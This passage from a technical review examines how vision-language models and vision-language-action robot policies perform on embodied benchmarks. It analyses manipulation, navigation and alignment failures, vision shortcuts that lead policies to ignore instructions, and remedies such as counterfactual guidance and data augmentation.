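Yang and colleagues conclude that VLMs do well at high-level tasks and struggle with low-level manipulation. The difficulty with manipulation is well supported, but it doesn't extend to all low-level tasks, since GPT-4o was about as successful at navigation as at housework. In a sample of GPT-4o's failed manipulations, 44% were due to planning errors, mostly wrong estimates of where the gripper should be, and 33% were due to misreading the picture.

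In *AsgardBench*, Tupini, Liden and colleagues (2026) comment that agents on ALFWorld, a text version of such household tasks, and on EmbodiedBench can often compete by using textual priors or memorised action templates. A template is the reverse of an object prior, since the action then depends on the instruction and ignores the scene:

$$\pi(a \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid \ell).$$

The runs without images clearly show that the models don't need sight for many of these tasks. It is less clear whether the models memorised anything, because the prompts supply a lot of help. Each ALFRED prompt, for example, includes ten worked examples. Without them, success on the simplest ALFRED tasks fell to around 40%, from 64% for GPT-4o and 72% for Claude. In separate runs, removing the simulator's feedback lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and Claude's by 8. The tests are therefore zero-shot only in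 that nobody changed the models' weights.

Tupini and colleagues built their own benchmark so that following a template would fail. Its 108 tasks keep the instruction the same but vary the scene. For example, a model told to drink coffee from a mug and put the mug away may find that the mug is dirty, and then that the sink is too full to wash it in. The simulator reports only whether each action succeeded, and a "find" command puts the object in view, so the model doesn't need to know how to navigate.

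Under those conditions, images more than doubled the success rate of all but the weakest models. The models were therefore adjusting their plans to what they saw, not only repeating a fixed sequence of steps. Detailed text could partly make up for missing images. In one variation, the simulator's feedback included the reason for each failure, such as that a mug must be in the sink before it can be washed. With those explanations and no images, some models, including Qwen3-VL, did at least as well as they had with images and only the success signal. But models given the explanations still did much worse without images than with them.

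Many of the remaining errors came from misreading the scene. Models confused clean dishes with dirty ones and failed to track whether they were holding something. The simulator draws held objects floating at the bottom of the image, so the researchers added a translucent hand. Every model did worse without it, and one mistakenly located the coffee mug it was holding on the dining table. VLMs had similar trouble with object states in still photographs. Such errors would spoil a plan even if the model correctly predicted the effect of each action.

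### Aiming at an object already in view

To find out which skills fail, Peng, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents*, tested 15 VLMs on each skill separately. Their benchmark, NativeEmbodied, has 1,085 tasks in simulated rooms. The models choose how far to move and how many degrees to turn, with no shortcut such as "go to the fridge". The four separate skills are:

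- **Perception:** list the visible objects, where they are and what they rest on.
- **Planning:** carry out a multi-step task, with ready-made commands for getting around.
- **Navigation:** get within a metre of an object that is visible from the start.
- **Alignment:** turn and tilt the camera until the crosshair at its centre is on an object that is already in view.

| Model | Perception | Planning | Navigation | Alignment |
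|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.3 | 58.6 | 50.0 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.6 | 67.9 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 68.4 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 84.0 | 72.5 | 63.2 | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76.4 | 37.8 | 61.1 | 12.7 |

(Perception is a score for the accuracy and completeness of the list, so it isn't directly comparable with the other columns, which are success rates. The paper's text credits GPT-4o with the only alignment score above 50%, but that score belongs to o3.)

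Alignment doesn't depend on how the object is normally used, so an object prior can't explain these failures. The task needs a little geometry. If the camera's 90° field of view is horizontal, an object halfway between the centre and the right edge of the 640-pixel image is about 27° off-centre. A model that can't calculate this angle could still use its 15 steps to turn a little, look at the new image and correct itself.

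To do that, the model has to know that turning right moves everything in the picture to the left. This is about the simplest example of environment dynamics, and some of the older models showed little sign of using it. At its closest, GPT-4o was 87 pixels from the target on average, hardly better than the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL at 89 pixels.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 26 pixels on average, or under 5°, and Claude Opus 4 came within 29 pixels. Both models could evidently identify which way to turn but often failed to complete the task. That looks like imprecise perception, or a tendency to stop too soon, rather than an inability to predict what turning does.

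Peng and colleagues also tested which skill limited performance on longer tasks by supplying Claude 3.5 Sonnet with each skill. A correct written description of every scene barely helped. A "look at" command helped a great deal when the task was to find an object and aim at it. Ready-made plans and the ability to jump to a visible object helped with fetching things and with answering questions about a room. These results are better evidence than the separate scores because they show what happens when a weakness is removed, but they come from a single model.

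Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 to reason before each action improved their perception and planning but made their alignment and navigation worse. Reasoning in words doesn't automatically make up for poor aim, at least with these models.

### Losing track of the body

*HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer VLMs a harder version of the test, in which they controlled a simulated human body in 41 furnished houses. In each of 1,218 episodes, the model had to find a given kind of object, such as a couch, and walk up to it. If the object was a bed, a couch or a toilet, the model then had to make the body sit down.

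Every half second, the model sees the view from the body's head and picks one movement, such as walking a certain distance, turning by some angle or sitting down to a given height. A separate program turns the command into motion. The body can't lose its balance, but walls stop it and it can knock things over.

This arrangement separates bad decisions from bad motor control, which other tests often mix. In *CAST* (2025), for example, a VLM that chose movements for a separately trained robot policy did poorly, partly because the VLM misread the scene's geometry and partly because the policy made errors. In HumanCLAW, the body walked 97% of the commanded distance and turned 99% of the commanded angle on average.

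A stage counted as a success only if the model completed it and recognised that it had done so. The last column covers only the 597 episodes that involve sitting.

| Model | Found the object | Walked up to it | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 58.5% | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
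| Qwen3.6-27B | 51.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% |

Siyao and colleagues' argument that recognising the object isn't the bottleneck holds for Gemini 3.1 but not for Claude 4.8. The object came into view in 69.9% of Gemini's episodes, and Gemini acknowledged it in 64.9%. It came into view in 55.7% of Claude's episodes, but Claude acknowledged it in only 32.6%.

Most models fail more often after finding the object than before. Across all nine models, 68% of the episodes in which the model found the object ended without a successful approach. In 30% of these failures, the model stopped too far away and reported that it had arrived. In another 20%, it reached the object but kept going, and in 14% it was stuck against an obstacle and kept giving the command to walk. GPT-5.5 got within 20 centimetres of the object in 27.7% of episodes, but stopped there in only half of those.

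In 58% of the episodes where a model reached a seat but then failed to sit on it, the model lowered its body where it stood, with no seat beneath it. In another 14%, it sat on the wrong object or the floor. It never tried to sit in only 19% of these episodes.

These models associate sofas with sitting and issue the right command at roughly the right moment. Static alignment and an object prior are enough for that, but not for predicting where the model's hips will be after the command. Siyao and colleagues describe this missing ability as anticipating the spatial relation that each action will produce, which is forward prediction about the model's own body. However, a model that misjudged its current distance from the sofa would fail in the same way, and the many false arrivals show that models often did misjudge it.

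### How much of the failure is the interface?

The VLMs in HumanCLAW received only head-camera images and a written history, with no sense of touch or posture. A person backing onto a sofa can feel the seat against their legs, but the models had no such feedback, and the seat goes out of view when the body turns its back to it. The lack of contact feedback may partly explain why the models bumped into things in 35% to 51% of their steps. Testing people with the same camera and commands would show how much of the problem comes from these restrictions.

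The software around the model also had a huge effect on its score. Siyao and colleagues tested changes to it on 100 episodes with Gemma 4:

| Setup | Walked up to the object | Sat on it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27% | 18.9% |
| No written history | 11% | 0% |
| Ten images per step instead of one | 13% | 3.8% |
| No intermediate goals | 30% | 0% |
| No check before each action | 2% | 0% |

The sitting figures are rough, since 18.9% seems to be ten successes in 53 attempts. The drop from 27% to 2% is too large to be chance. The check is a short extra prompt about the movement the model has just proposed, such as whether walking forward would hit an obstacle. Answering it requires forward prediction, so the result could mean that VLMs predict the effects of movements usefully only when a prompt asks them to. But the check also stops the model from giving up before it reaches the object, and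 this might account for most of the benefit, since episodes without the check were much shorter.

There is a similar hint in Yang and colleagues' EmbodiedBench, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 16.7 percentage points more of the basic manipulation tasks with two worked examples of arm movements that included pictures than with examples in text alone. Two examples are too few to teach a model much physics, but they can show how the seven numbers in each arm command relate to positions in the image. Some of the failures with text-only examples must therefore have come from misunderstanding the controls. Zero-shot control of robot arms has since worked far better with careful explanations of the controls, as in *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026).

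VLMs still do poorly on some embodied tasks when they don't have to operate any controls. *Static and Plugged* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 VLMs with questions about single frames from robot tasks. The best scores were 88.7% for breaking an instruction into steps and 82% for identifying visual details. When the frame came from the middle of a task and the model had to identify the current step and the best next action, no model scored above 53.1%.

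This could be a weakness in tracking how actions change a scene rather than a problem with the interface. But a single frame may not show what the robot has already done. The smallest model, with about a billion parameters, scored 40%, only 13 points below the best one, which suggests that many of the questions were either easy or ambiguous. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and people then reviewed them. The models in this study all date from 2025 or earlier.

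### Judging whether an action can work

Before acting, a robot should detect when an action is bound to fail, such as opening a kitchen drawer that a spoon has jammed. *PAC Bench* (Gundawar, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) tests VLMs on similar cases in simulated scenes. A robot might have to lift a block that holds up another, or stack an object on one too small to support it. The VLM's task is to determine whether the action is possible and, if not, what prevents it.

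There are ten scenes of each kind, and each scene appears from three viewpoints. Averaging over the viewpoints gives these scores:

| Obstacle to the action | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another object rests on the target | 60% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| The target is part of an unstable pile | 13% | 0% | 7% | 63% |
| The shapes or sizes don't fit | 13% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
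| The target is out of reach | 17% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

This is weaker evidence that VLMs can't predict the effects of actions than it first seems. Static alignment can nearly solve the easiest case, because "there is a block on top of it" would make a good caption, and plenty of text explains that the top block has to come off first. Judging reach or fit requires estimating distances and sizes, so those failures could come from poor spatial perception. The unstable pile requires the most prediction, since the model has to foresee what will fall.

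The scores are hard to trust, however. Qwen 3 gets 63% on unstable piles where GPT-4.1 gets zero, an implausibly large difference in understanding of physics. The paper also lists Qwen 3's overall average as 3.3%, although its scores on the simulated scenes average about 31%. Elsewhere in the benchmark, no model exceeded 36% on colours in web photographs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored zero on these but 50% on pictures taken by a humanoid robot. VLMs can name colours, so the answer key or the required format was probably at fault.

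The section on affordances, the actions that an object makes possible, is scored against one annotator's list of the three most common uses for each kind of object. For a chair, these are sitting on it, climbing on it and putting things on it. The best model, Llama 4 Scout, named at least one of the listed uses for 40.9% of objects on average, and hardly any model could name all three. An object prior should have helped here, because the correct answers are the customary uses. The low scores therefore can't be evidence that the models rely on such a prior, and may mostly reflect a mismatch between the models' wording and the annotator's.

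Gundawar and colleagues also asked about real scenes in front of a humanoid robot. One question was whether the robot could keep food on a plate, which it could not because the plate was upside down. GPT-4.1 mini did best, with about 22%, though it had scored zero on every simulated scene. Grading such answers against a written explanation is very error-prone. For the simulated scenes, a more reliable method is to let the robot try to lift the block and record whether the pile falls.

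## When a robot policy ignores its instruction, is image-text pretraining the cause?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) that has learned to close a particular drawer may keep closing it when someone asks for the spoon inside. Roboticists call choosing an action from the scene alone a vision shortcut. The demonstrations used to turn a VLM into a robot policy offer a simpler explanation for this than image-text pretraining does, even though the shortcut looks much like an object prior in a model without robot training. Most of these demonstrations show one task per scene, so the instruction adds almost no information to the image.

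### Why ignoring the instruction can cost nothing

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derive this explanation from information theory. Let $v$ be the image, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the demonstrated action. The entropy $H(\ell \mid v)$ measures how uncertain the instruction still is to someone who has seen the image. It is zero if each image goes with only one instruction, and 1 bit if two are equally likely. The mutual information $I(a;\ell \mid v)$ is the amount by which seeing the action as well reduces that uncertainty:

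$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

Mutual information is symmetric. The same quantity is therefore also the amount by which the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action:

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell)$$

Suppose that training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. The lowest average loss is then $H(a \mid v,\ell)$ for a policy that uses both inputs and $H(a \mid v)$ for one that sees only the image. Combining the equations gives the price of ignoring the instruction:

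$$0 \;\le\; H(a \mid v) - H(a \mid v, \ell) \;\le\; H(\ell \mid v)$$

Suppose a training set has two scenes. In the kitchen, the instruction is always "close the drawer". At a table with a lemon on it, the instruction is always "put the lemon on the plate". Each image determines its instruction, so $H(\ell \mid v) = 0$ and a policy that ignores language reaches the same loss as one that uses it. If a user then asks for the spoon in the kitchen, training has never penalised the policy for closing the drawer instead.

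If half of the kitchen demonstrations instead show the robot taking out the spoon, the two instructions are equally likely on the first frame and call for different movements. A policy that ignores them adds 1 bit to its loss there and would carry out the wrong task half the time.

That penalty falls to 0.28 bits when there are 20 demonstrations of closing the drawer for each one of taking out the spoon. It also applies only while the image isn't enough to identify the task. Once the arm is heading for the spoon, the image is enough. If the arm starts toward the spoon after 10 of 100 frames, the average penalty over the demonstration is a tenth of the penalty on the first frame. Xu and colleagues note that demonstrations of different tasks rarely share more than a few similar frames.

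The inequality shows that training may reward attention to the instruction very little, but it does not prove that training will produce a policy that ignores the instruction. For that step, Xu and colleagues rely on the claim that an image-only policy is simpler and therefore easier to learn, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The inequality also does not depend on the backbone, so training would give a network with no pretraining the same weak incentive to use the instruction.

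### Policies that manage without an instruction

LIBERO, a widely used benchmark of simulated robot tasks, offers a way to test this explanation. It has four suites of ten tasks each. The tasks in the Goal suite all share one scene, while in the other three suites the scene largely determines the task. If the explanation is right, removing the instruction should reduce performance most on Goal.

*When Vision Overrides Language* reports what happened when researchers removed the instruction from three finished VLAs: OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0's successor, π0.5. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, instead trained a policy that never received instructions. The table gives success rates without the instruction, with the normal rates in brackets:

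| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | π0 | Policy trained without instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 83.2% (97.6%) | 68.2% (98.8%) | 28.0% (96.8%) | 90.2% (97.8%) |
| Object | 98.2% (98.4%) | 56.6% (98.2%) | 26.8% (98.8%) | 99.6% (98.8%) |
| Long | 85.0% (94.5%) | 71.6% (92.4%) | 15.6% (85.2%) | 86.0% (92.0%) |
| Goal | 10.0% (97.9%) | 10.2% (98.0%) | 3.4% (95.8%) | 9.8% (97.4%) |
| Average | 69.1% (97.1%) | 51.7% (96.9%) | 18.5% (94.2%) | 71.4% (96.5%) |

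On Goal, three of the four policies score within a point of 10%, which is what a policy would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. On the other suites, the scene alone is often enough to identify the task. π0's low scores could mean that it depends more on language, or only that empty prompts, which were not in its training data, disrupt it.

Lian and colleagues got a similar result on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot. The policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design trained with them. So success on this benchmark depends little on understanding language.

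These results show that an ordinary policy could ignore its instructions and still do well on these benchmarks, not that it does ignore them. Another experiment by Lian and colleagues suggests that it uses them. They trained policies with and without instructions on two large collections of real robot recordings, then tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, which they present as key evidence for the vision shortcut. But the ordinary policy scored 55.2% there, so its instructions probably helped it considerably. They also describe the two training losses as comparable, but the loss without instructions (0.13) is over 60% higher than the loss with them (0.08), so the instructions evidently still carry some information in varied real recordings.

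### New requests in old scenes

A more direct test is to ask the policy for something new in a familiar scene. LIBERO-CF, the benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language*, does this with 50 new tasks. Some involve objects that were only background during training, and others involve objects absent from the policy's fine-tuning data.

π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the scene's old task 60.9% of the time. It touched the object named in the new instruction in 30.8% of attempts, so clumsiness explains only part of the failure. OpenVLA-OFT was far worse. It completed 0.4% of the new tasks, and in 78.6% of attempts it carried out the old one.

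The researchers then removed the old task's object from the scene and repeated one group of the new instructions. Averaged over the three VLAs, success rose from 20.0% to 40.0%, and the rate of touching the named object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. The policies must therefore have had some of the necessary skills but failed to use them when the familiar object was present. A scene with fewer objects also leaves fewer ways to make a mistake, so not all of the gain comes from removing the policies' attraction to the familiar object.

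Tests of π0.5 on a real robot arm showed the same pattern. One scene had cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, which have the same shape and require the same movement. The researchers fine-tuned the policy on 20 demonstrations for one can and a single demonstration for each of the others, and it still made mistakes about which can to take. With three identical white cups in a row, it went to the correct cup in only 20% of trials for one of the two positions with little training and 30% for the other.

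### Following the words to the wrong place

If the demonstrations are the cause, the instruction should also be a possible shortcut, not just the image. In a training set where the lemon is always in the same place, a policy could learn that "lemon" means "reach there" and never look for the lemon. The same inequality applies with $p$ as the object's position, so $I(a;p \mid \ell) \le H(p \mid \ell)$, and the right-hand side is close to zero if the object hardly ever moves.

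*Seeing Is Not Reaching* tells the two shortcuts apart by keeping a familiar scene but requesting a different object in it, one that stood somewhere else in its own training scene. A policy that follows the scene goes to the old task's object. A policy that follows remembered words goes to where the requested object stood in training, and a policy that looks for the object goes to where it is now.

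Of the six VLAs tested, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA followed the scene. The three π models (π0, π0-FAST and, in most episodes, π0.5) followed the instruction to the remembered place. These three respond to the words but fail to connect them with the picture, so "ignoring the instruction" is the wrong description for half of the models tested.

The researchers also checked whether this connection existed before robot training, in PaliGemma, the VLM that all three π models start from. When they moved a wine bottle, PaliGemma's attention from the bottle's name shifted to the bottle's new position, and a comparison over nine objects showed the same tendency. π0 and π0-FAST had lost this connection after their first, general stage of robot training, before any fine-tuning on LIBERO. π0.5 had kept it but still mostly reached for the old position.

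To find out why, they cut connections inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the part of the model that generates movements directly, or indirectly, by changing how the model processes the image. In 200 episodes with moved objects, the intact policy reached for the right object 29 times. Cutting the route through the image reduced this to 0, and cutting the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the policy managed 199 of 200 without the direct route. So π0.5 was using the object's visible position, but a memory of the old position usually overrode it through the direct route.

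Attention is an imperfect measure of what a model has located, and even π0.5 barely distinguished some objects, such as the barbecue sauce, by name. But the interventions do not depend on interpreting attention, and they show that a policy can fail even when it has the relevant ability.

A coffee-making task in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) revealed a shortcut from single words to movements. The robot had to grasp one of two objects, named either by position or by colour. In training, "red" went with a downward movement. The researchers then recombined the instructions and layouts so that the red object could be on top, using only places the robot had already learned to reach. The table shows how often each policy grasped the correct object, where guessing gives 50%:

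| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

GR00T-N1.6's 5% is more informative than a score near 50%, because the policy could be wrong that consistently only if it told "red" from "blue" and then moved in the direction each word previously required. Being-H0.5 mostly took the upper object regardless of the instruction. π0.5 often stalled, perhaps because the word and the image prompted opposite movements that cancelled out.

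Policies also picked up false cues about the progress of a task. In training episodes for packing a meal, two burgers were on the table at the start, and the robot packed one before the fries. A single burger on the table had therefore always meant that the first step was over. When a test began with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went straight for the fries.

### The same demonstrations with different backbones

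The demonstrations don't fully explain the shortcut, because backbones trained on the same demonstrations don't all take it. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained VLAs on two LIBERO tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. A policy took the shortcut if it attempted the task that matched the camera angle instead of the one in the instruction. When the angles differed greatly, π0 did this in 99% of swapped episodes and π0.5 in all of them, while SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did.

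Gerigk and colleagues also built versions of SmolVLA with other VLMs. Most were more prone to the shortcut than the original, and the version with PaliGemma was the worst. Qwen2.5-VL had the best general benchmark scores of the VLMs tested, yet the policy built on it also took the shortcut often. The choice of VLM therefore affects how often a policy takes the shortcut, but better benchmark scores don't guarantee that it will do so less.

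SmolVLA avoided the wrong task but completed only 10% of the swapped tasks, which makes its record less impressive. The comparison also doesn't show which property of a VLM matters, because the backbones differ in size, architecture and training data. All of them learned from images and text, so image-text pretraining as such cannot explain the differences in their results.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes two such properties, small backbones and coarse images, which developers accept so that robots can react quickly. On a test of locating objects and places from descriptions, shrinking the VLM InternVL-3.5 from 8 billion to 2 billion parameters cut its score from 27.5 to 6.0. Further training on spatial and robot data raised the smaller model's score to 29.5, but limiting the model to a single 224-pixel image lowered it to 7.5. These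 limits could well explain why a policy confuses similar objects in a cluttered scene. They explain the coffee task less well, because GR00T-N1.6 had only two objects to choose from and its errors were too consistent to come from poor vision.

### What happens when researchers change the data

The derivation predicts that a policy will follow instructions better if its training includes several tasks per scene. A small trial on a real robot arm in *When Vision Overrides Language* supports this. When π0.5 was trained on 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and none of the alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts at four alternative tasks. Adding one demonstration of each alternative task raised this to 8, and adding two raised it to 22. The extra demonstrations also teach the movements, so the gain does not come purely from following instructions better.

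*CAST* describes a way to get this variety without collecting more recordings. A VLM looks at a moment in an existing recording and proposes another instruction that the robot could have followed there, together with a simple command such as "turn left". A second policy, trained only on such commands, generates the movement. The new instruction and movement then join the training set as an alternative ending. The justification is a lower bound to set beside the earlier upper one:

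$$I(a;\ell \mid v) \;\ge\; H(c \mid v) - H(c \mid \ell, v)$$

Here $c$ is the simple command. Giving each image several possible commands raises the first term, and making each instruction imply only one of them keeps the second term low.

Both policies use PaliGemma and differ only in whether their training data include the alternative endings, so the comparison isolates the effect of those endings. Adding them roughly doubled the success rate on 27 instructions for a wheeled robot in real buildings and a park. It also doubled the success rate for a robot arm when the scene contained distracting objects. Without distractors, when the image alone was enough to identify the task, the two policies did about equally well, as the derivation predicts. The endings produced these gains even though human judges rated only about 70% of the new instructions as correct.

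Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, changed even less. Standard robot data give one instruction for a whole recording, so the text stays the same as the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. Park and colleagues kept the same recordings and added descriptions of the movement in each segment. In about 84% of episodes across five families of VLA, the robot then moved in the direction that a correction specified, up from about 53%, where chance is 50%. However, task success did not consistently rise, and the policies remained unreliable on harder instructions, such as taking a particular path around a transparent barrier.

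### Amplifying the instruction

Another kind of remedy leaves the policy as it is and exaggerates the instruction's effect while the robot is running. Counterfactual Action Guidance, the method proposed in *When Vision Overrides Language*, computes one movement with the instruction and one without, and extrapolates from the difference:

$$a_{\text{guided}} = a_{\text{image only}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with instruction}} - a_{\text{image only}})$$

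Suppose that without an instruction the policy would move 10 cm left, towards the familiar object, and that when asked for an object on the right it would move 4 cm left. With $\omega = 1.5$, the value used for π0.5, the guided movement would be 1 cm left. With $\omega = 3$, the value used for OpenVLA-OFT, it would be 8 cm right. If the instruction makes no difference to the movement, guidance has no effect.

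On LIBERO-CF, guidance reduced completion of old tasks more than it increased success on new ones. With no further training, it raised π0.5's success on new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8% and cut its completion of the old task from 60.9% to 43.5%. When a separately trained image-only policy supplied the comparison, success on new tasks reached 21.7% and completion of the old task fell to 36.2%. OpenVLA-OFT, which had responded to instructions least, improved only from 0.4% to 2.1% on new tasks, even with the separate policy.

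Amplifying the words of an instruction can hurt a policy that uses them to recall a location. After *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved a can of soup, π0.5 reached for it in 21 of 50 episodes, but in only 5 when guidance amplified the words. The paper therefore strengthened the effect the words have through the image and subtracted their direct effect on the action. Without any training, this raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8% on one set of tasks with moved objects. Correct reaches for the milk rose from 0 to 46 of 50. Since the change added no knowledge, the policy must already have had most of the knowledge it needed.

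### Changing what training rewards

The LangForce method changes the training objective. Lian and colleagues add a reward for actions that reveal which instruction the robot was following:

$$\log \pi(a \mid v,\ell) - \log p(a \mid v) = \log \frac{p(\ell \mid v, a)}{p(\ell \mid v)}$$

The reward is large when the instruction makes the action much more likely than the image alone does. The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. Of the 11.3-point gain on SimplerEnv, 2.3 points came from adding 64 learned tokens that pass information from the VLM to the part that generates movements. On a real arm trained to pick up four vegetables from the same scene, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%.

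The theory behind these gains is less certain than the measurements. If every image determined its instruction, both probabilities on the right would be 1 for any demonstrated action, and the objective would have nothing to reward. This limit comes from the data, so changing the loss would not remove it. The program also departs from the formula by estimating $p(\ell \mid v, a)$ with tokens in place of the action. These tokens have access only to the image, so they add no information about the instruction beyond what the image provides. The method may work for another reason, such as preserving the VLM's ability to process language, which the ordinary policy visibly lost in training.

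LangForce also seems to help only with choosing the right task. When Park and colleagues reran its failed episodes with a written correction, 6.0% succeeded. Rerunning them without a correction, using a different random seed, recovered 9.5%, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Gerigk and colleagues trained the policy to rely less on the image to identify the task. During training, a small classifier predicts the task from the visual tokens, and training updates the visual part of the policy to make the classifier fail. This makes the instruction a more reliable cue than the image. On the swapped camera angles, π0's success rose from 0% to 48% and its shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%. The method failed in one of three training runs with π0.5, and it lowered that policy's average success on the original tasks from 66% to 45%. The experiments covered only pairs of tasks.

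### Does the fault lie in the original VLM?

Most of these failures involve a skill that image-text pretraining does teach. To pick up the Sprite instead of the Coke, a robot has to match a word to part of an image, which is static alignment. The movement is the same for either can. Taking the wrong can is not a failure to predict what an action would do, so missing knowledge of environment dynamics is a poor explanation. PaliGemma's attention to the moved wine bottle suggests that the original VLM could make the match, and that some robot training then damaged or overrode that ability.

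There is even some evidence that image-text pretraining helps. *CAST* trained a policy without a VLM backbone on its enriched data, and this policy did worse than the VLM-based one on every kind of navigation task and struggled most with complex instructions. The two policies also had different architectures, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* has less of this problem in an experiment that added image-text and video-text data to a policy's robot pretraining. In an unfamiliar simulated room, the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five, rose from 3.86 to 4.09.

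But these results do not show that VLMs understand dynamics. A policy that reproduces a demonstrated movement can succeed without predicting anything, and the same paper reports 97.4% on LIBERO for a policy with no robot pretraining. Neither high LIBERO scores nor shortcut failures are good evidence of whether a VLM understands dynamics.

Image-text pretraining could still contribute indirectly. It teaches a VLM to link words to parts of images but not to movements, so robot training has to teach the link between words and movements. It has to do so from demonstrations in which the scene, or a remembered place, predicts the right movement as well as the instruction does. Gerigk and colleagues found that earlier training on varied robot actions gave the instruction more influence from the start, which fits this account. A proper test would compare two backbones of the same design, only one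 of which had also learned from the effects of actions. Both would be fine-tuned on the same demonstrations and then given new instructions in scenes from those demonstrations. The backbones that Gerigk and colleagues compared differ in too many other ways to settle the question.

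## Which part of a pretrained model limits robot control?

In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared nine VLMs fairly by turning each one into a robot policy with the same recipe. For some of the VLMs, they also froze, retrained or randomised parts of the model. Of the parts they tested, the vision encoder most needed to change. This finding is about what the encoder extracts from an image, and does not by itself mean that a VLM doesn't know what actions do.

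### One recipe for nine models

Zhang and colleagues added only two things to each VLM. One is an extra token, the action query, which comes after the image and the instruction. The other is a small action head, which reads the VLM's final vector for that token:

$$\text{actions} = \text{head}\big(\text{VLM}(\text{image}, \text{instruction}, \text{query})\big)$$

For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the head has 6.6 million parameters and the VLM has 3.8 billion. The added parameters stay below 1% for every model, so almost everything the policy can do must come from the VLM's own weights after robot training. That training penalises the distance between the predicted and demonstrated movements, plus errors in predicting whether the gripper should be open or closed.

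The policy gets a single camera image. It gets no readings of the arm's position, because it could learn movements from those readings without using the image. It also doesn't use the random sampling by which π0 and many other VLAs generate movements. In the paper's tests, the success rate of one π0 policy varied by up to 20 percentage points between runs from the same starting positions.

The policies were trained and tested separately on three benchmarks. In Calvin, a policy learns in three simulated scenes and then must carry out five instructions in a row in a fourth scene with different colours. Its score is the average number of instructions completed per attempt, over 1,000 attempts. In SimplerEnv, a policy trains on BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, and then attempts four simulated tasks 24 times each. The third benchmark is LIBERO's Long suite.

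| VLM | Calvin (out of 5) | SimplerEnv | LIBERO Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.86 | 48.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.06 | 46.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| PaliGemma 2 | 3.41 | 57.3% | 46.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

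### Do better VLMs make better policies?

Zhang and colleagues compared these results with each VLM's average score on general benchmarks, most of which consist of questions about images. The correlation was 0.84 on Calvin, −0.36 on SimplerEnv and −0.19 on LIBERO. KosMos-2, the smallest model and one specialized for locating objects, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

They did not test why Calvin is different. One possibility is that broad visual experience helps on Calvin because the test scene is unfamiliar, while LIBERO tests policies in the scenes they trained in, and LIBERO's Long suite requires little attention to instructions. This doesn't explain SimplerEnv, though, where broad experience should also help because policies train on real images and are tested on simulated ones.

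The Calvin correlation may also be weaker evidence about general ability than it appears. It mostly reflects a gap between model families, because all six Qwen models beat the other three, but the smallest Qwen model did best. The general scores for PaliGemma and KosMos-2 are also approximations, because developers had tested those models on only a few of the benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues averaged the available scores and lowered the result to account for the missing ones.

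The lack of a correlation elsewhere is also uncertain. With nine models, a measured correlation of −0.36 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.4. KosMos-2 leads on SimplerEnv only because it stacked the cube in 7 of 24 attempts, while every Qwen model failed all 24. On the other three tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B leads KosMos-2 by 78% to 71%.

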